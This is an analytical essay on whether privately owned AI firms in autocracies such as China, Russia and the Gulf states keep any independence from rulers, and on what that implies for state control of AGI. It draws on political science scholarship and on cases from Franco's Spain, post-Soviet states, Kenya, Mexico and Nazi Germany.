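# Whether private firms in autocracies preserve any pluralism, and what that means for control of AGI

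## What private ownership and pluralism mean under an autocrat

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, which Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund. He owned 67.4% of it in November 2026, according to registry filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). But government agencies have told selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they need official approval before they travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. It is unclear how far the rule extends to lower-ranking employees.

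DeepSeek is privately owned, but that may not matter politically, because China is an autocracy, a regime whose rulers no free election can remove and no independent court can overrule. Most autocracies have private companies, which employ skilled people, deal with foreigners and know things that officials do not. Rulers can take much of this away from them. Residual pluralism is whatever power to decide, refuse, know or leave remains outside the ruler's control, and people disagree about whether private firms have any. Some think that firms under tight state control still keep some useful independence. Others think ownership makes no difference, and still others think private firms make the ruler stronger because they do his work better than his own officials would.

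The dispute matters more now that some of these firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Liang, for example, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that AGI remained his aim, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

### Linz's limited pluralism

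Discussions of independent groups under a dictator usually start with a 1964 essay on Franco's Spain by the political scientist Juan Linz. Scholars at the time mostly placed regimes between two poles, democratic and totalitarian. Linz thought Spain was neither and called it authoritarian. Linz and Stepan reprint his four-part definition in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*. Authoritarian regimes are "political systems with limited, not responsible, political pluralism"; they have no elaborate guiding ideology; they seldom mobilise the population; and a leader or small group rules within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice. "Not responsible" means, roughly, that the groups answer to no electorate.

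Linz thought limited pluralism was the most distinctive feature of authoritarian regimes. Brooker explains in *Non Democratic Regimes* that the limits can be severe or moderate, written into law or merely enforced in practice, and can apply only to political parties or to interest groups as well. For pluralism to exist, some groups must be independent of the regime and have some political influence. The Catholic Church was one such group in Franco's Spain.

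A totalitarian regime has no such pluralism. Its official party has a monopoly of power and has destroyed almost every independent body that existed before it, in both politics and the economy. By that standard, a country with a large private sector is not totalitarian. But it may not be authoritarian in Linz's sense either, because he and Alfred Stepan later added two more types of regime. They did so because the old scheme classed 116 of 125 countries without long-standing democracy as authoritarian, which made the category nearly useless. In post-totalitarian regimes, such as Hungary in the 1980s, the party keeps its monopoly of politics but tolerates some private business. In "sultanistic" regimes, such as the Philippines under Marcos, private business continues but is subject to one man's whims.

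A private firm's independence depends a good deal on where its standing comes from. Under authoritarian rule, most independent groups are older than the regime and have their own influence, whereas under post-totalitarian rule, private companies exist because the party decided to allow them. China's AI companies look much more like the post-totalitarian kind, since they developed under a party that had once abolished private enterprise.

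Linz listed businessmen with the Church, the army and the monarchists among the groups that constrained Franco in Spain. He had worked on a 1959–60 study that asked business people about politics in 460 interviews. Domper Lasús and Ponce Alberca (2023), in *Political Science, History, and Dictatorships*, checked his view against provincial governors' reports on a 1967 election to part of Franco's legislature and party files on local notables from 1975. The governors' reports describe many groups competing for influence. Timber companies in Soria backed a candidate who, they hoped, would stop town councils from taking back public forests, and farmers' organisations in Valencia helped a citrus grower to an unexpected win. But all the groups were loyal to Franco, and the two historians conclude that none could challenge or even limit his power. The groups sought his support, which he gave or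 withdrew as it suited him.

This evidence only partly supports the conclusion. The legislature had no control over the government, so an election to it reveals little about whether business could veto policy, and no provincial governor would have recorded a decree that Franco dropped for fear of alarming investors. Still, the evidence should lower confidence that having many interest groups provides a check on the ruler. Linz seems to have moved somewhat towards his critics' view, writing in *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* that Franco had subordinated the limited pluralism to his own power and designs.

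Part of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as pluralism. Linz requires independent roots and some influence, while his critics require a separate source of power that can hold out against the ruler. A company that lobbies well for a subsidy meets Linz's standard but not theirs. The critics' standard is probably the right one for AGI, because people hope pluralism would allow somebody to stop a ruler, or at least slow him down.

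### Four meanings of "private"

Calling a company private can refer to who owns its shares, who appoints its managers, who makes its daily decisions, or who can overrule them. A company that is private in one of these senses is usually private in all four if the country has independent courts. In an autocracy, it can be private in some senses but not others, and much of the argument about captured firms comes from people using the word in different senses.

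By shareholding, DeepSeek is still private, though slightly less so than before its latest funding round. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom among the new shareholders, and state money made up 27% of the round, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* The round raised about 100 billion yuan at a valuation of about 608 billion, so investors bought roughly a sixth of the company, and the state's portion is 4 or 5% of DeepSeek.

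Liang also seems to control appointments. He led the company's first outside fundraising himself, in June 2026, despite speculation that a state chip-investment fund would lead it. He put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan, which according to Jiang ensured that he would keep steering the firm. He told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to work only on what makes its models more intelligent. This suggests that he doesn't take daily instructions from the government, although the government also likes that aim.

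DeepSeek has private owners, but it isn't fully private because the state can overrule them. Officials decide whether a researcher may fly to a conference, and they don't need to own shares in the company to do so.

A ministry may own a company outright, name its chief executive and then leave it alone for years. The managers of that state firm may have more freedom than those of a private firm whose founder gets a call from officials every week.

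A captured firm is a privately owned company that the state can direct on matters the state cares about. Such firms are hard to study because one that already does what the ruler wants may go for years without an order, and from outside it looks independent. Observers can tell the difference only when the ruler and the firm want different things. In a takeover, the state goes further and makes the firm's decisions itself, whether or not the owner changes.

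### How a state captures a firm without buying it

Most of the usual instruments are cheap, and several work mainly as threats.

- A party cell is a branch of the ruling party inside a company, made up of employees who are members. It gives the party a way to pass on instructions and to hear what is going on without relying on the owner.
- A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. The rights do not depend on the size of the stake, so 1% can be plenty.
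- Licensing makes it illegal to run a business, or sell a product, without permission. Model registration is the version for AI, and it has a particular point. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies them can run the model, given enough computing power. Once a company publishes them, as what the industry calls open weights, nobody can call them back, so a government that wants a say has to have it beforehand. In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relates. Days earlier the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained that foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps would stay outside the controls. The government's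 concern is with handing over the technology itself.
- Procurement makes the state a customer. A firm that lives on government contracts has a reason to be helpful before anyone asks.
- Travel bans hold on to the people, which for an AI laboratory is a large part of holding on to the firm. Chinese state companies have long kept their senior executives' passports. The 2026 curbs extend control to private firms and select people by their importance to the country, whoever employs them, and rules of September 2026 allow exit bans on anyone whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

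A state that uses all of these at once does not need to change who owns a firm. The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai call China's system party-state capitalism, an economy in which the ruling party's survival comes before growth.

### What might survive capture

People who think capture is incomplete tend to point to three things the firm still has. The first is its capabilities, which include engineers who know how to train a large model and are used to working together, the computers and the weights. The second is its ties to foreigners, such as customers, investors and research partners. The third is information about its models, its users and its own conduct that officials see only if somebody shows them.

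On the stricter reading of pluralism, it is not enough for a firm to have assets such as know-how and inside information, which the timber companies of Soria also had. Somebody must be able to use those assets to do something the ruler does not want. The plausible ways to do this are refusing an order, leaving, telling outsiders, and competing.

Private firms' capabilities would preserve some pluralism if engineers could refuse a task, such as training a model to identify dissidents from their messages, and the state could not replace them quickly enough to make the refusal inconsequential. Engineers could also refuse covertly by working slowly or carelessly, which is probably more common. Capabilities would also preserve some pluralism if they allowed other firms to compete seriously with the ruler's favourite laboratory.

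Foreign ties are evidence of pluralism if staff, money or model weights can leave the country, or if a foreign partner's threat to withdraw changes what the ruler does. Export revenue alone is very weak evidence, because it goes to a company the ruler can direct and may just pay for more of what he wants.

Information would count toward pluralism if it led to disclosure, for example if an employee told the public, a foreign government or a rival faction in the ruling party that the laboratory had built something dangerous. Keeping facts from the ruler also counts, as a kind of refusal, but it can be harmful because the managers may be hiding that the model is unsafe.

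In each of these cases, it helps to ask whether the ruler could undo the damage once he noticed it. He can eventually replace an engineer who refuses to cooperate, but he can't take back model weights once they are published.

### One state laboratory, one captured laboratory, or several

Suppose that the same ruler gets the same AGI, and vary only who built it. Three arrangements are worth comparing:

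1. One state laboratory, which the government owns, staffs and runs.
2. One captured private laboratory, with its own shareholders and managers, whom the state can overrule.
3. Several captured private laboratories, each open to the same pressure, which compete with one another.

Comparing the state laboratory with the single captured private one shows the effect of ownership, and adding more captured laboratories then shows the effect of rivalry. Comparing one state laboratory directly with several private ones would mix the two effects, since any extra freedom might come from the number of laboratories rather than from who owns them. States can run rival laboratories too. In the Soviet Union, nearly all the conflict between interests took place inside bodies that the regime had created, and Linz and Stepan regard this as closer to bureaucratic politics than to pluralism.

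Counting laboratories can also overstate how independent they are of one another. Tencent, for example, develops its own AI models and is now also a shareholder in DeepSeek.

China in late 2026 is closest to the arrangement with several captured laboratories. Private investors hold most of the shares in DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, though state investors have small stakes in some of them. Size does not seem to have required state ownership. By Jiang's figures, the stock market valued Zhipu at US$95 billion in June 2026, well above DeepSeek's valuation at the time.

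Russia has two large AI developers. Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, is a bank majority-owned by the state. Yandex is private, but it belongs to a group of Russian investors who bought it from its Dutch parent in 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine had made its foreign ties untenable.

In the Gulf, the leading developers have much closer ties to the ruling families. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. In Abu Dhabi, a government research institute makes the Falcon models, while G42 is formally a company with outside investors, including Microsoft. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother, so the man who runs the company and those who could overrule him belong to the same family. Linz and Stepan list a "high fusion of private and public" among the marks of sultanistic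 rule, and the phrase describes G42 fairly well, whether or not the rest of the category fits the emirate.

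## The view that captured firms still keep some independence

A person can accept that Beijing is able to overrule DeepSeek whenever it likes and still think it matters that DeepSeek is private. Overruling a firm isn't the same as running it, and on this view the ruler leaves the running to other people because he has to. The argument has three premises:

1. Some money, skilled staff and equipment belong to people outside the state, who can use them to pay for opposition or to survive the punishment for refusing an order.
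2. A ruler who needs what a firm makes must leave its managers some discretion, because his officials don't know how to make it.
3. Managers with discretion will sometimes decide things differently from how the ruler would have decided them.

If all three hold, a country with captured firms keeps more pluralism than it would with state bodies in their place. This conclusion is modest. It can be true even if Alibaba would never stand up to the Communist Party, as long as Alibaba keeps a little power that a ministry would otherwise hold.

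The claim about money and staff concerns open opposition, and it would apply even to a firm whose product was useless to the ruler, such as chewing gum. The claims about discretion also cover managers who never openly oppose him. The distinction matters because most of the historical evidence is about money, while most of the evidence about AI companies is about discretion.

### Friedman and Dahl

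The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the claim about money in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), where he argued that markets keep economic power separate from political power, so that one can offset the other. A radical who wants to start a magazine in a capitalist country only has to persuade a few rich people to pay for it. Where the state owns the presses and employs everyone, he has to persuade officials to fund an attack on themselves. Friedman made a similar point about jobs, noting that some writers whom Hollywood studios had blacklisted for their politics kept selling scripts under other names because producers wanted good scripts.

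Friedman thought private enterprise was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient. He listed Fascist Italy, Franco's Spain and tsarist Russia among countries with private enterprise but no political freedom, so he is a poor source to cite for the claim that private firms alone protect anyone.

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a government is more likely to tolerate its opponents when it has more to lose from suppressing them than from tolerating them. Suppression puts more at risk when many groups have their own money, knowledge and organisation. Private ownership often spreads these resources, but Dahl didn't think it was enough. McMann's *Economic Autonomy and Democracy* quotes his later judgement that a capitalist economy favours democratisation up to the level of polyarchy, his word for democracy as it exists in practice, and hinders it beyond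 that.

Dahl's version is more useful for thinking about captured firms, because it makes independence a matter of degree. The more the ruler would lose by punishing a firm, the more independence it has.

### When business money has hurt rulers

Political scientists have tested the claim about money mostly in regimes that hold unfair elections but let opponents run. Radnitz (2010), in *The Color of Money*, compared six former Soviet republics. In Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, mass protests brought down the government after fraudulent elections between 2003 and 2005, while the regimes in Azerbaijan, Belarus and Kazakhstan survived. Radnitz attributes the difference to privatisation, which in the first three countries had created a class of business owners whose interests sometimes clashed with the regime's. After the fraud, these owners helped pay for the protests and showed others how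 widespread the discontent was. Countries that did not privatise had no independent business class, and their oppositions were smaller and weaker.

The wealth in this account is dispersed among many owners. It is movable only in the sense that they could spend it on protests at short notice, and it did not have to be held abroad. But the regimes were arguably weak already. Georgia's government had lost control of two breakaway regions, Ukraine's president was at the end of his second term and trying to install a successor, and Kyrgyzstan's president fled on the day that protesters stormed his offices. With only six countries, it is hard to tell whether business money brought down rulers who would otherwise have lasted or helped remove rulers who were already about to fall.

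It is also unclear how much democracy resulted. Radnitz himself argued in a 2009 chapter, *A Horse of a Different Color*, that the events in Kyrgyzstan are better seen as a coup, and the political scientist Lucan Way points out that the fall of post-communist autocrats in these years did not always bring full democracy. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because people can check a ruler without being democrats.

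Junisbai (2012) raises a more serious challenge in *Improbable but Potentially Pivotal Oppositions*, doubting that privatisation explains much. She gathered data on privatisation and opposition movements across the region's autocracies since independence. According to Pitzer College (2013), where she worked, she also drew on nearly 200 in-depth interviews, some with billionaires who had become opposition leaders. Many capitalists did join the opposition, but Junisbai thinks that whether businesspeople obey, oppose or flee depends mainly on how the regime's formal and informal rules distribute economic opportunities.

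Radnitz uses Kazakhstan as a negative case, but Junisbai's *Improbable Oppositions*, a study of opposition leaders in five former Soviet states, classes it as a market reformer and finds that privatisation can produce insiders who will publicly oppose a powerful ruler. So owners may well turn against a ruler and lose. If Junisbai is right, wealth gives an owner the means to oppose the ruler, but the motive probably comes from how the ruler treats him. If so, a ruler who lets AI founders get rich has less to fear from them than the amount of private wealth would suggest.

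### Bank credit in Kenya and Cameroon

Business money can also matter in ordinary election campaigns. *Financing Africa's democratic opposition* (Arriola 2014) reports that sitting presidents or their chosen successors won 75% of presidential elections in sub-Saharan Africa after 1990. Their opponents might have done better by uniting, but a politician who has spent his own money building a following in his ethnic group won't deliver those votes unless he is paid before the election. The president can pay him out of the treasury, whereas an opposition candidate has to ask businesspeople for the money.

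The businesspeople need loans, and if the government controls the banks, it can deny credit to anyone who funds its opponents. Once financial reform lets businesses borrow elsewhere, they can give money to both sides without losing access to loans.

Arriola tested this on African elections between 1990 and 2005. CDDRL's *Opposition in Africa* (2007), an early presentation of the work, gives the number of countries as 33. The number of commercial banks and the availability of private credit predicted opposition coalitions more consistently than electoral rules, the quality of democracy or ethnic divisions. He then compared Kenya and Cameroon. Daniel arap Moi's government in Kenya was short of cash and had to reform the financial system, and businesses eventually had enough autonomy to fund the opposition. Paul Biya's government in Cameroon had oil money and refused to. Credit to business dropped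 sharply, business stayed allied with Biya, and the opposition stayed divided.

The important factors here were dispersed lenders and the ease of moving cash between candidates. The theory doesn't require anyone to hold wealth abroad. But Kenya's government had run out of money, and a ruler in that position has trouble buying endorsements whatever the banks do. Some of the effect that Arriola attributes to credit may therefore come from the government's shortage of money. Ajwang and Lugano offer another explanation of why coalitions form. In *From political novices to strategists*, they argue that opposition leaders learned to coordinate through repeated elections.

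DeepSeek looks fairly independent by Arriola's standard, because Liang's own money kept it from depending on a state bank. But China has no opposition party that he could finance.

### How the PRI ran out of money

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed for seven decades and lost the presidency in 2000. Greene argues in *Why Dominant Parties Lose* that dominant parties win by turning public resources into jobs, cash and favours for supporters, without needing much fraud or repression. State companies were a large source of these favours. They produced nearly 23% of Mexico's gross domestic product before the financial crisis of 1982 and 5.5% by the 2000 election, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *With close look at Mexico, government professor explains why powerful parties lose* (2007). After the privatisations, the PRI could no longer outspend its rivals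 so heavily.

Greene's team conducted 1,500 in-person interviews, and he surveyed party leaders and activists about their views and when they had joined. People who joined the opposition in the 1960s and 1970s were more radical than those who joined in the 1990s. This fits his account, in which only zealots would join a party bound to lose while the PRI was rich, and their platforms put off the average voter. In a later article covering many countries, *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, Greene (2010) found that dominant parties survive even poor economic performance as long as they can use public resources for political purposes.

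Selling Mexico's state companies could weaken the PRI by depriving it of their money. The buyers did not have to fund the opposition, and it did not matter whether they were Mexican or foreign, or could take their wealth out of the country. So private ownership may weaken a ruler even when every owner is timid, which is a stronger argument than the one about rich patrons. However, the crisis of 1982 had already weakened the regime and led to the privatisations.

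The lesson does not easily apply to captured AI firms. The PRI could no longer use the companies once it sold them. Beijing can use a licence condition or a phone call to get what it wants from a laboratory it never owned, so private ownership limits its power less.

### Who can afford to refuse

Friedman's point about jobs has received less attention than his point about rich patrons, but it matters more for an engineer who is thinking of refusing a task. McMann calls the ability to earn a living independently of the state "economic autonomy". She describes a school director in the former Soviet Union who founded a local branch of a political party. Provincial authorities fired him three times between 1991 and 1997. Other members had similar trouble at work, and the branch shrank from 100 people to 12. He could not find a job beyond the local officials' reach, so he and his fellow leaders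 dissolved the branch, although the same party was thriving in other regions.

According to Puchalska's (2007) review of *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, McMann compared two Russian provinces, Samara and Ulyanovsk, with two in Kyrgyzstan, Osh and Naryn, and conducted 252 interviews. Russia was richer and had more mature institutions, yet McMann found Kyrgyzstan more democratic, and she thinks economic autonomy explains why. The resource in her account is a livelihood, which people have when there are many employers whom officials can't pressure. That livelihood is movable if people can take their skills elsewhere. Foreign ownership plays no part in the argument. The provincial authorities were still strong enough to ruin a schoolteacher, even though the Soviet state had only recently collapsed.

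Puchalska objects that nearly all of the millions of people who brought down communism worked for the state. This is a good objection to any claim that nobody protests without economic autonomy, but a weaker one to McMann's main point, because she allows that people without it may join a single protest and is mostly interested in activism that lasts for years. Puchalska also points out that private owners can be as dangerous as officials. Businesspeople in the city of Tolyatti bought shares in two newspapers whose staff refused to work for them, and had one editor beaten and another killed.

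An engineer at a captured AI company works for a private employer but has little economic autonomy in McMann's sense, because officials can pressure that employer. If she refuses a task, another large Chinese developer may hire her as long as she has annoyed only her boss, but probably not if she has annoyed the party. The travel curbs also make it harder for her to look for work abroad.

Money is also easier to give to an opposition than a data centre is. An owner can divide money, hide it and give it away quietly, and the opposition can spend it on almost anything. A single employee could in principle copy an AI company's model weights, but most of what the company has is useful to dissidents only if the company itself does something the ruler dislikes.

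### Discretion in China's AI companies

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines whether China's AI companies have enough discretion to do that. Cheng and Lim, both legal scholars, think that commentators exaggerate how far Beijing runs AI by command, and that the state and the companies negotiate a lot. They studied 15 companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology designated as AI National Champions between 2017 and 2019, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and two facial-recognition companies, SenseTime and Yitu. Their sources were corporate constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts, policy documents, press reports and a few interviews.

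State bodies own 6.17% of these companies on average and have no stake in ten of them. The average falls to about 3.6% without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker that is 41.6% state-owned. However, these figures leave out some of the most important stakes, because they cover only parent companies or main operating companies, and the state often takes its golden shares in subsidiaries, including those of Tencent and Alibaba.

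When the state does invest, it usually gets seats on the board and leaves daily management to the founders. The state carrier China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and promised not to buy more without the consent of the controlling shareholders. In return it got a board seat and a place on a new committee that advises the board on strategy, large investments and research. At the insurer Ping An, the party secretary of a state investment company sits on a similar committee, and Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the members' opinions and suggestions.

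Cheng and Lim interpret this as influence without control. That seems right for everyday management, but the Ping An example is also what we would expect if the state had control and nobody chose to test it. Golden shares are harder to reconcile with the claim that boards keep their powers. Cheng and Lim themselves say that these shares usually carry a veto over matters such as investment direction and executive appointments, which are among a board's most important decisions.

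The evidence on regulation is stronger. Local governments mostly use money to get companies to follow national policy. Shenzhen, for example, has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research and training of AI models. Local officials also want impressive projects, which help them get promoted, so companies can choose among cities and bargain. Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads in 2022, before China had national legislation on who is liable when one crashes. Meituan, a delivery company, began commercial drone trials in Shenzhen in 2021 and got formal approval from the national aviation regulator only in 2023. Companies also help shape the national rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on the country's top political advisory body to propose policies that would speed up the commercial use of self-driving cars.

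Cheng and Lim give two main reasons why a powerful state would hold back like this. The first is that AI changes quickly, and companies under traditional state control tend to be slow. This is close to the premise that a ruler who needs a firm's output must leave it alone to some extent. The second is that companies with little state ownership attract less suspicion from foreign regulators, especially American ones. This is much weaker evidence of independence, because a ruler who wanted complete control would also have a reason to hide it.

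Cheng and Lim's last argument disputes some economists' claim that Chinese AI companies benefit from police contracts because they gain access to surveillance data. It draws on the terms of such contracts. Yitu sold a facial-recognition system to railway police in Nanjing and had to hand over the source code, documentation and development tools without keeping copies. It also had to return and delete the data. Huawei's contract to run a government cloud service in Sichuan required it to return all related information and destroy its copies, with a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it failed.

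These terms are evidence against the idea that companies can freely use state data. But they show the state keeping information from companies, and the argument for pluralism depends on companies having something the state lacks. The Yitu contract even gave the police the code, which should have made them less dependent on Yitu.

Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public sources don't reveal every channel of state influence. They also can't rule out informal data-sharing known only to founders or senior executives. This limits their conclusion considerably, because a ruler in a political dispute would probably rely on methods that leave no public document, such as a phone call or a closed party meeting.

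### Ordinary business and political decisions

A sceptic could accept all of Cheng and Lim's findings and still argue that they show independence only in ordinary business. A company can choose which city to test its drones in because the authorities don't mind which one it picks. None of Cheng and Lim's examples involves a company refusing something the central leadership clearly wanted, so the examples can't show whether the companies are captured.

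The sceptic is mostly right about this evidence, although there are some signs of political disobedience elsewhere, such as the social media company Weibo's failure to carry out some censorship orders. But the objection assumes that ordinary business is easy to separate from politics, and at an AI company it often isn't. Managers decide which research to pursue, how long to test a model, what it will refuse to do and whether to publish its weights. DeepSeek had been publishing weights for years before the government proposed its export controls of 2026. Beijing seems not to have minded, but if it had, it would have found out too late to stop their release. Such discretion can matter even if it lasts only until an official notices, although the registration of open models is presumably meant to remove that delay.

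Defenders of the view can also argue that ordinary independence is worth preserving because it may matter later. The business owners who paid for protests in Georgia and Ukraine had presumably spent most of their time making money, and would have looked harmless a few years earlier. When the rulers got into trouble, these owners had resources that the rulers did not control. A private laboratory with its own managers and a team used to making decisions might likewise matter in a succession struggle, unless the ruler had already found a way to take it over without ruining it. This seems plausible, but the benefit depends on the ruler getting into trouble for some other reason, as happened in most of the historical cases.

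Discretion also might not make AGI safer. Baidu and Meituan used theirs to move faster than national regulators, and in 2024 one of Baidu's taxis in Wuhan hit a pedestrian. A laboratory's managers might use their discretion to refuse a dangerous order, but they might also use it to skip a safety test that the ruler would have wanted.

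## The view that ownership makes no difference

The sceptic's objection that Baidu and Meituan decide only what officials don't mind may apply to everything a captured firm does. People who think ownership makes no difference believe that such a firm is free only where its choices can't hurt the ruler, so its freedom is no use to anyone who hopes pluralism will hinder him. In their view, the firm makes decisions only with his permission, and he will overrule any decision he starts to care about, including any that somebody tries to use against him.

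Republican philosophers similarly argue that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if he does as he likes all day, because he needs the master's permission. But their argument is about the slave's status, whereas the argument about firms is about what they can actually bring about. A slave who needs permission can still run away while his master is asleep. The argument about firms therefore works only if the ruler finds out in time what a firm has done, can reverse it, and thinks overruling the firm is worth the trouble.

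People often confuse a strong and a weak version of the claim. The strong version is that ownership makes no difference at all, so if Beijing nationalised every AI company, nobody would be less able to refuse or leave. The weak version is that ownership makes no difference in a crisis, when the firm and the ruler want opposite things and the ruler thinks a great deal is at stake. The weak version is more relevant to AGI, because a ruler is unlikely to treat AGI as an everyday matter.

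The weak version is hard to refute, because whenever a firm gets away with refusing the ruler, a defender can say that he can't have cared very much. A fair test needs evidence of how much he cared that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as repeated public orders or the force he was willing to use.

### Chinese firms with and without state owners

In *Beyond Ownership* (2014), the legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng argue that large Chinese firms are much alike, whether state-owned or private. Both kinds have privileged access to markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and help carry out state policy. Milhaupt and Zheng call this "capture", but they use the word differently from how this report has used it so far. They mean that firms capture the state, by winning favours from it in return for serving its leaders' goals.

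One study found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms were or had been members of party-state bodies such as people's congresses. The same was true at eight of the ten largest internet firms. Private firms also got a lot of public money. The carmaker Geely received US$141 million in subsidies in 2011, more than half its net profit.

Officials also gave private firms orders they had no legal power to give. In 2010 the national planning agency called in the main producers of cooking oil and told them to freeze prices for four months. They complied, although the agency formally controlled the prices of only a few goods. In 2009 the state-owned Shandong Steel acquired 67% of Rizhao Steel, a private competitor, under a provincial plan to restructure the industry. Rizhao's owner had repeatedly objected and tried to protect the company by listing 30% of its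 assets in Hong Kong.

They also think the state controls its own companies less than people assume. In March 2010 the agency that holds the state's shares ordered 78 central state companies to leave the property business, which wasn't their main business. Fewer than a quarter had done so by December 2012, and many had expanded their property holdings. The agency also planned to put about two dozen smaller state companies under a new holding company. The companies resisted, and a year after its creation the holding company had acquired only one of them. State companies pay dividends to the government, but more than 92% of what the central ones paid in 2012 went back to them as subsidies.

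When the government did get a state company to comply, it often acted as a regulator rather than an owner. Maotai and Wuliangye, two state-owned liquor makers, were punishing distributors who sold below a minimum price. The planning agency summoned their executives and warned them that this broke competition law, and the companies stopped. The state could have instructed them through their boards, but the agency used the same method it had used on the cooking oil producers.

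This evidence has some weaknesses. Seats in people's congresses are largely symbolic, and Milhaupt and Zheng counted former members and members of local bodies. An owner may want a seat because he fears officials, or because he hopes to lobby them, as Baidu's chief executive did. The cooking oil producers' obedience doesn't show that private firms are easier to command, because freezing a price for four months is cheap and easy to check, whereas the order to leave the property business meant giving up a profitable line of work. Nearly all the evidence is from before Xi Jinping tightened the party's hold on business. Milhaupt and Zheng also stop short of the strong claim, since they say that ownership still matters in some respects and that the state's control over private firms has limits.

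Their findings about state companies also count against the permission argument. Housing prices were one of the government's top priorities, by their account, and it gave a direct order to companies it owned outright. Most of them ignored it for nearly three years. So the ruler can't overrule anybody he likes on any matter he cares about. Ownership may still make little difference, but if so, it's because state and private firms both have some room to disobey.

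### Control without ownership

The party has since given itself more ways to direct private firms. In *The State and Capitalism in China*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) argue that from the late 2000s China's economy shifted from what they call state capitalism to party-state capitalism. Under state capitalism, the government kept its own companies in strategic industries and wanted them to create wealth, while private firms pursued profit with relative autonomy. Under party-state capitalism, the main aim is to monitor and control firms so that the party survives politically.

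One kind of evidence is that party cells have spread to over two-thirds of non-state firms. Another is state shareholding. During the stock market crash of 2015, state funds bought shares to stabilize the market, and at the peak they held stakes in half of all listed companies. Party and state bodies have also bought golden shares, which are small stakes that come with a say in how a company is run. In 2016 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, bought 1% of an internet company in Beijing and put a director on its board who could veto content. In 2021 a state fund took 1% of a ByteDance company and 1% of Weibo, with a board seat at each. Pearson and colleagues conclude that the government now seems to value control more than ownership, or at least no longer thinks it needs ownership to have control.

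The law also treats state and private firms alike. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids them to hand critical data to foreign countries. Even foreign ownership gives little protection. Pearson and colleagues list more than two dozen cases since 2017 in which China pressed multinationals to apologise for political errors, such as listing Taiwan as a country on an airline's website.

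They think these changes began as reactions to things that frightened the leadership, including financial instability, corruption, the Arab Spring and Edward Snowden's revelations about American spying. If that's right, a firm can lose its permission without doing anything to provoke the ruler. China's private technology companies had much the same owners before and after the crackdown on platforms that began in 2020, but the government had become much more worried about the risks they posed.

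Blanchette (2020) goes further in *From “China Inc.” to “CCP Inc.”*, writing that the line between state-owned and private firms has blurred "to the point of irrelevancy". But he also thinks a growing number of firms have aims that diverge from Beijing's or clash with them. He mainly argues that it's difficult or impossible to tell where the party's influence ends and a firm's autonomy begins. This is a problem for outsiders deciding whether to trust a Chinese company, but a boundary can exist even if they can't find it.

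There is better evidence that the party can intervene than of how often it does. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to tell how much party cells affect a firm's decisions, and they think many small and medium-sized businesses remain private in a meaningful sense. So the strong claim is probably false for a restaurant or a button factory. But a company that might build AGI is much closer to the large, politically important firms they have in mind.

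### Contracts and threats in Nazi Germany

Historians of Nazi Germany have argued about the same question with access to company archives. Temin (1991), in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning in the 1930s*, found the two economies alike in important ways, even though the Soviet Union had abolished private ownership of industry and Germany hadn't. He made roughly the permission argument: the Nazis treated property as conditional on its use, so owners who didn't serve the regime's goals could lose it.

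Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, disagree. The state rationed materials and licensed investment, but they find that firms still had ample scope to decide what to produce and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, the regime usually let firms decline or choose among contracts that divided the costs and risks differently. De Wendel, a coal mining company, refused in 1937 to build a plant for turning coal into fuel, and in 1939 the chemical company IG Farben turned down an economics ministry request to make more rayon for tyres. Buchheim and Scherner give several reasons for the regime's restraint, including its belief that private property made firms more efficient.

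In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* (2009), Hayes accepts that the regime preferred inducements to force, but thinks Buchheim and Scherner have left out the threats that made the inducements work. The regime forced the sale of the Junkers aircraft company in 1933. In 1934 it compelled private companies to fund Brabag, a new producer of synthetic fuel. In 1937 it took iron ore fields from the steel industry for a state-backed combine, the Hermann-Göring-Werke. The steel companies stopped resisting after Hermann Göring indicated that he would use the laws against economic sabotage on their leaders. By 1941, when the regime set up a company to exploit oil in conquered territory, the firms it approached simply paid their share. In Hayes's view, the regime used less force after 1938 because it had already made examples of some firms and executives had learned from them.

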